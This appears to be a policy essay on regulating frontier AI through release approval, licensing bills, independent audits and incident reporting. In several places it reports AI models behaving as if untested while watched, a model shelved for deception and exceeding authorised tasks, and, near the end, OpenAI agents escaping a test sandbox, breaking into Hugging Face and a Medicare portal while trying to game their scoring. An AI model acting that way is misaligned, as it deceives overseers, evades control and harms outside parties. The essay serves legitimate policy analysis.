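| Release approval | The finished model, its test results and its safeguards | A regulator judges whether the model is safe enough for the proposed use | Weeks or months after training | The company changes the model, restricts it or keeps it back |
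| Early access | The finished model | Government testers look for dangers, but nobody gives permission | 21 to 45 days | Officials can only warn or persuade |

A regulator deciding on a company licence or a training permit has no model to test, so it can assess only the company's preparations. That is useful for risks such as theft, which depend more on the company's security and staff than on the model. Assessing the company also fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that AI companies resemble banks more than drug makers. A regulator deciding whether to approve a release can test the model, but by then the company's staff may have been using it for months.

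The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator doesn't respond to an application. American drug law uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. If an AI regulator had too few staff, letting developers proceed after a deadline would let dangerous models through without review, while making them wait for approval would hold up harmless ones. Legislators who expect a weak regulator therefore have to choose which of these risks to accept.

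### The 2023 proposal

Much of the current debate goes back to a 2023 white paper whose co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarise the paper in *Frontier AI Regulation* and describe three problems that a regulator would face. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Developers cannot reliably make a model behave as intended once people are using it. And far more people could misuse a finished model than could afford to train one, so theft or careless publication of the weights could spread the danger very widely.

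These problems call for checks at different times. Because a model's abilities can be unpredictable, it makes sense to test it after training and again when someone finds a way to make it more capable. A company's security should be checked before it trains a model that could be stolen. Publishing a model's weights is a good candidate for advance approval, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

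In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about licensing. They proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply, which might include a licence to deploy frontier models and "potentially" one to develop them. They left open whether a licensing regime was warranted and feasible at that time. They also described a range of release decisions. A developer might release a model without restriction, release it with limits on how it responds to risky instructions, or hold it back until the risk falls.

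They acknowledged that co-authors from AI companies might bias the paper towards those companies' interests, and called that suspicion "healthy". The suspicion is worth keeping in mind, although a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to begin by suggesting that it might need a licence.

### Why approval works for medicines

The FDA is the best-known model for release approval. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress added this requirement after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, drug makers have also had to show that new drugs work.

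A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must specify which condition it treats, in which patients and at what dose, so that the trials test a definite claim. The company tries the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then often thousands, usually comparing them with patients who receive something else. FDA scientists examine the data themselves, and the agency aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it for review. If the agency refuses, it sends the company a list of the problems, and the company can do more work and resubmit.

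Requiring approval before a product is sold also leads companies to produce the evidence the regulator needs. Drug trials are expensive and can ruin a product's prospects, so companies would run fewer of them if they could sell drugs without them. AI developers have a similar reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities, but they would have more reason to look if a regulator could refuse approval for lack of evidence.

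Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how well this would transfer in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a product needs a government licence, and the licence depends at least partly on experiments that the developer has to carry out. They thought a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

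- it is hard to say what the product is
- nobody knows enough about the possible harms to put probabilities on them
- harm could spread from one system or place to others
- many different actors share the work of building, adapting and using a model

The product is hard to define partly because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan noted, developers keep changing their models. A model also has no single use comparable to a drug's approved use, such as treating high blood pressure. Doctors can prescribe drugs for unapproved uses too, but almost every use of a general-purpose model would be unapproved.

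Testing is also more reliable for medicines than for AI models, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Drug regulators have had decades to build up the kind of scientific staff that AI regulators still lack.

AI is in some ways easier to test than a drug, because copies of a model are identical, unlike patients, and testers can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon. A regulator could also create something like a defined use by attaching conditions to its approval. It might approve a model for answering questions but not for acting on a network without supervision, and ask for separate evidence before lifting that limit. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of the problems they found.

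### Early access without a veto

The current US federal arrangement is the weakest in the table. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

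The order told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, by 1 August. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public release may come later, so officials may see a model slightly earlier than the phrase "30 days before release" suggests.

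In other respects it gives them less. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allows only two days of access is still within the framework. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered", using a classified process that measures their ability to attack computers. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. Because the process is classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, but it can ask the government.

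Trump had postponed an earlier version of the executive order in May, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. The period for voluntary review fell from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

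The reviews may not be entirely voluntary. TechTarget suggested that businesses with government contracts might have to take part. This could make the reviews more common, but it would be a poor substitute for a legal duty, because companies without such contracts could ignore the pressure and outsiders would not know what had been agreed. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when a coalition asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

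Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the administration before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations of these models.

In September Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to models. A voluntary accord was signed the same day. An accord can start at once and doesn't need the votes of 60 senators, but a company can decline to sign it or leave when it becomes inconvenient. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies made the same complaint about the industry's voluntary commitments in general, which they said "reach only as far as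 tech companies will allow".

Two other Senate bills would make early access compulsory. Under Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports a fine for noncompliance of at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available. The text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and includes systems that combine several models. This definition would cover the team of small agents that a computing threshold misses, but a developer would have to judge for itself whether its model's performance posed a "serious risk".

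The older bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The tests would include sophisticated attempts to break a model's safeguards, and each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September.

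For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum fine under Warner's bill would be $36.5 million over a year, or about 7% of revenue. Under Hawley's bill it would be $365 million, or 73%. A company earning well from an unregistered model might choose to pay the fine under Warner's bill, but would be very unlikely to accept the one under Hawley's.

Neither bill has become law, and neither would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer could hand over its model, learn that it was dangerous and release it anyway. Testing would still have some value, because the testers could warn hospitals to fix their software, and a developer that ignored a written warning would struggle to defend itself in court after an accident.

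### Proposals that would let the government refuse

Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block the release of certain AI models that it judges unsafe, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft bill would also oblige developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities.

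According to another Reuters report, which Ya Libnan carried as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary would be able to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not immediately establish what would count as "reasonable".

Under this draft, a developer wouldn't need permission, but the government could intervene. The difference from a licence matters most when officials are slow, because a release would go ahead even if nobody at the Commerce Department had looked at the model by then. It would also matter who has to go to court. If the government needs a judge's order to block a model, the company could release it during the case. If the government can act first, the model stays off the market until the case ends, and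 a mistaken decision could cost the company a great deal of money.

Negotiators had not settled these points when the talks stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that there was no bipartisan agreement. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress. Trump had already said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill anyway.

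The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit a plan before starting work on an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

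Companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, so that the department could check what they told it (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology develops. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, ten-year bans from the industry, and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

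The bill is much less specific about how the department should decide. Its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, promises clear rules and a process for reviewing models, but sets no deadline for decisions and no level of acceptable risk. Congress would leave the hardest part, working out how to decide, to a department that doesn't exist yet.

The scope of the ban is a bigger problem. Superintelligence normally means AI well beyond human ability, but the summary's definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI, and arguably some models already on sale. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, and today's chatbots can do that. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the department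 could supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities. But a company would have trouble telling which models could ever get a permit.

In September, Cappelletti wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November, Wilkins thought the bill was gaining support but was unsure whether moderate Democrats would back it. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors of all these proposals would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could still veto any that pass.

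### OpenAI shelves a model

Companies also set their own conditions for releasing models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing a *Wall Street Journal* account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

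A company's own review before release has advantages over a government's. OpenAI's staff already had the model, knew how they had trained it and could run any test they liked. They didn't have to prove their case to a judge. The decision also meant giving up a planned release in a very competitive market.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote that the large developers had taken no meaningful steps to back up their promises to stop. It cited Meta's statement that it would "stop development" in some circumstances, a similar one from OpenAI, and Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment if a model outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is only partial evidence against this criticism, because OpenAI halted a release, while its promise was to halt development. It released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

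OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and decided that GPT-6.2 was good enough. GPT-6.2 may well have behaved much better, but a legally required government review would have given at least one of those roles to someone outside the company. The regulator could have asked what OpenAI changed, repeated the failed tests on GPT-6.2, and checked whether the company had altered the pass mark between the two models.

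A government approval requirement would also apply to developers with worse judgement. The public hears about a model that a company holds back, but rarely about one that was narrowly approved after an internal disagreement, so this case is weak evidence of how often companies' own release checks fail. California's law helps a little because it holds a developer to any release standard in its safety plan, though that standard can be low. A company's staff can still use a model after the company shelves its release or the government refuses approval, unless the rule also covers internal use.

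### Objections to a legal gate

A common worry is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Anderljung and colleagues expected the computing for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the rules would probably affect only a handful of rich firms. Small start-ups would then never need to apply, but a company trying to become a frontier developer would have to wait for its first licence while its rivals carried on under theirs. A fixed deadline for decisions would reduce the existing licence holders' advantage, as would judging all applicants by the same published test.

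The established companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator, because most experts on frontier AI work for those companies or could get a job there. Anderljung and colleagues ask whether a waiting period between jobs in industry and at the regulator would help. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, said in a post on X that Newsweek quoted that technology executives already write the laws that regulate them. But companies can gain this influence without a licensing system. A confidential framework that officials negotiate with developers is at least as exposed to it as a regulator that must publish its decisions and reasons.

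The weakness of the tests is a more serious objection. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 realistic tasks and never does anything seriously harmful. By a statistical rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, which here is 3 in 10,000. At ten million tasks a day, the model could then cause up to 3,000 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves no better in tests than in use.

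Tests of an AI model before release can miss rare failures, just as drug trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them. A side effect usually harms one patient at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug, but one AI failure might harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Approval based on such tests could even increase the danger if it led hospitals and power companies to trust the model too much.

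Besides test scores, a regulator could require evidence that the safeguards would hold if the model misbehaved, and it could allow only a restricted release at first. It could also refuse to approve a model when the tests provide too little information. Refusal would be unpopular, and it is the decision a voluntary system is least likely to produce.

Delay matters partly because developers update their models often. A company that changed a model every month and needed 30 days' review for each change could never sell the current version, and it might have to wait to fix a security flaw. Drug regulators deal with this by sorting changes by risk, so a manufacturer needs approval for a major change but can report a minor one afterwards. An AI regulator could do the same, treating a new tool or a large increase in ability as major and a repair as minor. Companies' own rules can also cause delay.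 OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its own stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Foreign competition is Trump's main reason for opposing mandatory controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be open to a pause if it could be verified and included China, but thought such a pause unlikely. In the meantime, he wants democracies to pace their development through strong regulation while making it harder for China to catch up.

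The strength of this objection depends on how long the delay is. A 30-day review delays a developer by at most 30 days, which matters little if the lead is measured in months. An open-ended pause while Congress creates and staffs a department could eliminate the lead. A licence with strict security conditions might even help preserve it by making it harder for foreign governments to steal models.

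The hardest objection to release approval is that companies use models internally first. A company can have thousands of copies of a new model writing code and running experiments long before it plans to sell the model. That summer's incidents had made this concern less theoretical, and in its letter of 16 September the coalition asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The executive order, Warner's bill and the Senate draft all focus on some form of release, and H.R. 10538 is the only main proposal that would clearly require permission before a model exists.

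Drug law suggests a way to close this gap without asking a regulator to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The FDA reviews a company's trial plans after laboratory testing but before the first volunteer takes the drug. An AI law could likewise require a developer to notify the regulator before first using a new frontier model outside a sealed test environment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. The developer could proceed after a few weeks unless the regulator objected. The regulator would then have to review many models that the public never sees, and would need to inspect companies often enough to know whether the test environments were really sealed.

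## Independent audits and who appoints the auditor

Someone has to go inside the company to check whether a test environment is sealed. Government inspectors could do this, but few would have the expertise. Illinois and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors, as stock markets do for company accounts. The weakness, as in accounting, is that the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor.

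### An audit from start to finish

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would require large developers to commission an annual audit of whether they had kept the promises in their safety plans. For example, if a plan promised that the company would test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a safety officer would read the results before staff started using the model, the auditor would check whether both had happened.

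The auditor first settles the scope, which in this case means listing every model the company trained during the year, including any it never released, and choosing some to examine. The company must then give timely access to the records, systems and staff the auditor reasonably needs, including the blacked-out parts of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor could compare the date of each test report with the date staff first used the model, then ask the officer what result would have led to a refusal.

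This works only if somebody recorded the dates at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill does not provide for contemporaneous records, so oversight begins too late. A memo the officer wrote the week before the audit may be honest, but the auditor cannot tell it from an invented one.

The auditor checks the company against its own plan. For example, the auditor might find that the officer read the results in time for nine models out of ten, but that staff used the tenth for 11 days before the officer read its results. The report must explain any material deviation and describe whether the company "substantially complied". It must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have real power to carry it out. This would help address Carlucci and colleagues' finding that public documents name nobody who can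 pause a model.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to federal officials. The bill is unclear about whether officials can see the rest. Under one clause they get a redacted report on request, but under another the developer must send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but it does have to follow its own plan, so a report of those 11 days would be useful evidence in a case against it.

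### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies today consists of tests on a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that such tests can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The testers examine the public product, while staff use a riskier research model with wider permissions.
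- The company changes the product after the test, for instance by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together, as when software chains many harmless-looking steps into an attack.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine an AI company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors would need to account for the hardware because a large amount of unexplained computing might be an undisclosed training run.

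Company audits and model tests cannot replace each other. A developer could follow every procedure in its plan and still have a dangerous model, because the plan was poor or the tests missed something. An audit is still needed to check whether anyone at the company read the test results.

The paper has nearly 50 authors, including employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models. Compulsory audits would create work for such organisations, so the paper's proposals on how much auditing to require deserve more caution than its argument about misleading tests, which doesn't depend on who makes it.

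### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
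| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the models' inner workings, plus decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and a view of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
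| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

After a three-week audit, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm that the company had disclosed every training run above an agreed size. The highest level is for readers who assume the company is cheating, such as a rival government under a treaty.

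Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper appeared. Its authors counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models among the first examples. Their date for AAL-2 depended on companies and auditors investing in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets, and their dates for the top two levels depended on much larger investments starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

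That goal is realistic, but it leaves out some of the worst cases. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so they could miss a powerful model trained in secret. AAL-2 audits would be valuable against carelessness, which is probably much more common than fraud, but a government worried about a concealed AGI project would need something stronger.

A shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than cost. The organisations that specialise in outside assessment of frontier AI, including government institutes, probably had only a few hundred full-time employees between them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they warned that these figures were very uncertain. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in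 the state laws, $5 million would be 1% of annual revenue.

The paper proposes an accreditation programme to increase the number of auditors without admitting incompetent ones. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations would earn accreditation by having certified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do technical work under supervision, and academic researchers could train as auditors alongside their studies.

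A separate non-profit body would oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Lenient auditors would then risk losing their accreditation, provided that the body was willing to disqualify one when there were hardly any replacements.

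### Illinois's audits and the federal verifiers

Illinois's annual audits will start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). A developer could train a model in early 2027, use it heavily and replace it before the first audit.

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to undergo an annual audit of their promises. Very large developers must also retain what the bill calls an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

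To get a licence, an applicant must submit its testing methods, a procedure for keeping them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough. Once licensed, the verifier assesses the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and reports at least every six months. It can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems at any time. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the verifier must disclose any material limit on what it could see.

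Each report goes to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get it softened before the under secretary sees it. The developer must tell the verifier in writing within 14 days what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the under secretary must receive the opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill doesn't itself require the developer to make the corrections, but it requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

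If a verifier decides between reports that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the under secretary and the developer within seven days. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, so a verifier that took three weeks after the first worrying evidence to decide would still meet the deadline.

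The bill would add federal audits and replace the Illinois ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws targeted by the bill's preemption clause, which would override state law with federal law. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A senior OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

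### The auditor's conflict of interest

Under the July text, each very large developer would choose its own verifier, and large developers would choose and pay the auditors who check their promises. The bill bans any financial interest between auditor and company, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. For verifiers, it directs the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing their funding sources.

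These rules would stop the crudest forms of corruption, but auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because strict auditors lose clients. Brundage and colleagues make the same point, and note that today's evaluators also depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a company may be replaced when the next version is tested.

The small number of clients makes this worse. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Suppose the market had five AI developers, and one firm audited them all for equal fees and had no other work. Each would provide 20% of its fees, so the firm would fail the test. It could take on other work to lower that percentage, but consulting for the same five companies would create another conflict. Many experts also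 own shares in the companies they understand best. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also have strong protection from lawsuits. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection is defensible because auditors are much poorer than developers and might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous models, but it also gives them one less reason to be careful.

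The main remaining threat to a verifier is losing its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved failed to keep risk acceptable, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This rule encourages vigilance, but verifiers might also protect themselves by recommending a correction for everything they can think of, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

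Fathom, the non-profit that developed and promoted the independent verifier model, relies on philanthropists for funding and refuses donations from companies. Fathom's independence doesn't make the verifiers independent, because they will need clients.

The sponsors' revisions of November 2026 address two of these weaknesses by having the government assign evaluators and guaranteeing them access to models. A developer could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator, or punish a critical one by withholding its next model. But even a government-assigned evaluator would have a reason to please the developer if the developer paid it and could get it replaced the following year. Officials can also have favourites, so the method of assignment should be public and hard to manipulate.

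### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays the auditor comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit environmental audits to the regulator, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

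Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

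Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator had more accurate readings.

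Random assignment of plants makes this experiment much stronger evidence than a comparison of places with strict and lenient rules. Better incentives removed most of the old auditors' errors, so incompetence was not the main cause. But the researchers changed auditor assignment, payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that assigned auditors randomly but left developers paying them would be relying on an arrangement that the experiment did not test.

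### What carries over to a handful of AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each covered developer a fee and pay auditors from the pool. Audits cost a few million dollars at most, so the fees would be trivial for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues list such a pool, an industry levy and payment by insurers as options. They don't think the evidence is good enough to choose one, but want progress by the end of 2026. Their scheme requires someone other than the developer to pay from AAL-3 upwards, so an audit that the developer paid for could not reach that level, however much the auditor saw.

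Random assignment is harder when few people are qualified to do the audit. Gujarat's auditors took fairly standard measurements at hundreds of plants, but if only three teams can assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, each will soon work with the same developers again, and a conflict of interest may rule out one of the teams. A regulator could instead draw the lead auditor at random from an accredited list and let that auditor hire the specialists. The lead auditor would need general skill in gathering evidence and questioning people, which is less scarce than expertise in dangerous biology.

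Repeat checks may be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can run the same tests on a saved copy of the model, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Regulators should use this power on a random sample of assessments, as in Gujarat, as well as when they suspect a problem.

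An AI auditor's opinion about catastrophic risk is much harder to check. The technicians in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant as the auditor and compare the numbers, but nobody can measure the probability that a model will escape control. Bonuses for accuracy could therefore reward careful testing and record-checking, but not good judgement about the largest risks, and might even lead auditors to spend less time on those risks.

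A government also couldn't learn much from the averages if it repeated the experiment with five or six developers. It would have to judge the new system by reading the audits and redoing some of them.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

An accountant can check a company's accounts against published rules, but an AI auditor has no comparable definition of a safe model. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI lacks sufficiently detailed, generally accepted audit criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about the key risks.

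Outsiders often can't check the existing evidence either. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) find in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. A company may announce that, according to outside experts, any help its model gave with weapons fell below a threshold, but it will almost never publish the experts' procedure or explain the threshold.

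Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the lack of fixed standards as a strength of the FRONTIER Act. Licensed verifiers can update their methods as models change, which is a good argument for leaving methods out of the statute. But the bill also leaves verifiers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of thousands of deaths, a judgement that is more political than technical.

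Such a loose standard makes the conflict of interest more dangerous. In Gujarat, an auditor who wanted to please a client had to report a false number, which a technician could later expose. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who wanted to please a developer would only have to be optimistic about the benefits. Even if two verifiers are honest but disagree, a developer that can choose between them will hire the more optimistic one.

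The best reply to the objection is that auditors can still check whether a company kept its promises. In the earlier example, the auditor doesn't need a theory of safe AI to discover that staff used the tenth model for 11 days before the officer read the results. Such audits are feasible now, and they would address the coalition's complaint that the public can't tell whether companies follow their commitments.

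An auditor can hardly check whether a developer has kept a promise to "take appropriate action". Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for anyone to verify. An audit law could reduce this problem with little extra work by requiring the auditor to list every promise that was too vague to check and publish the list with the findings. Vague promises would then prevent a developer from getting a clean audit report, even though they would still protect it in court.

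## Incident reports, inspections and continuing monitoring

If a company's staff give a dangerous model too much access the week after an annual audit, outsiders may not find out until the next audit, almost a year later. Tests before release don't fill this gap, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second *International AI Safety Report*. A regulator therefore needs information between audits, which can come from the developer, routine figures about safeguards, inspectors, or employees who speak up.

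### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, and OpenAI traced the attack to several models, one of them unreleased. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to Fortune (2026). METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

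A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of this until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
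|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | Nobody in the Australian government |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in that looks like the work of AI agents | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| 10 August | An official tells a hearing that California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack | California's legislators |
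| September | News of the June break-in reaches Canberra | The Australian government |

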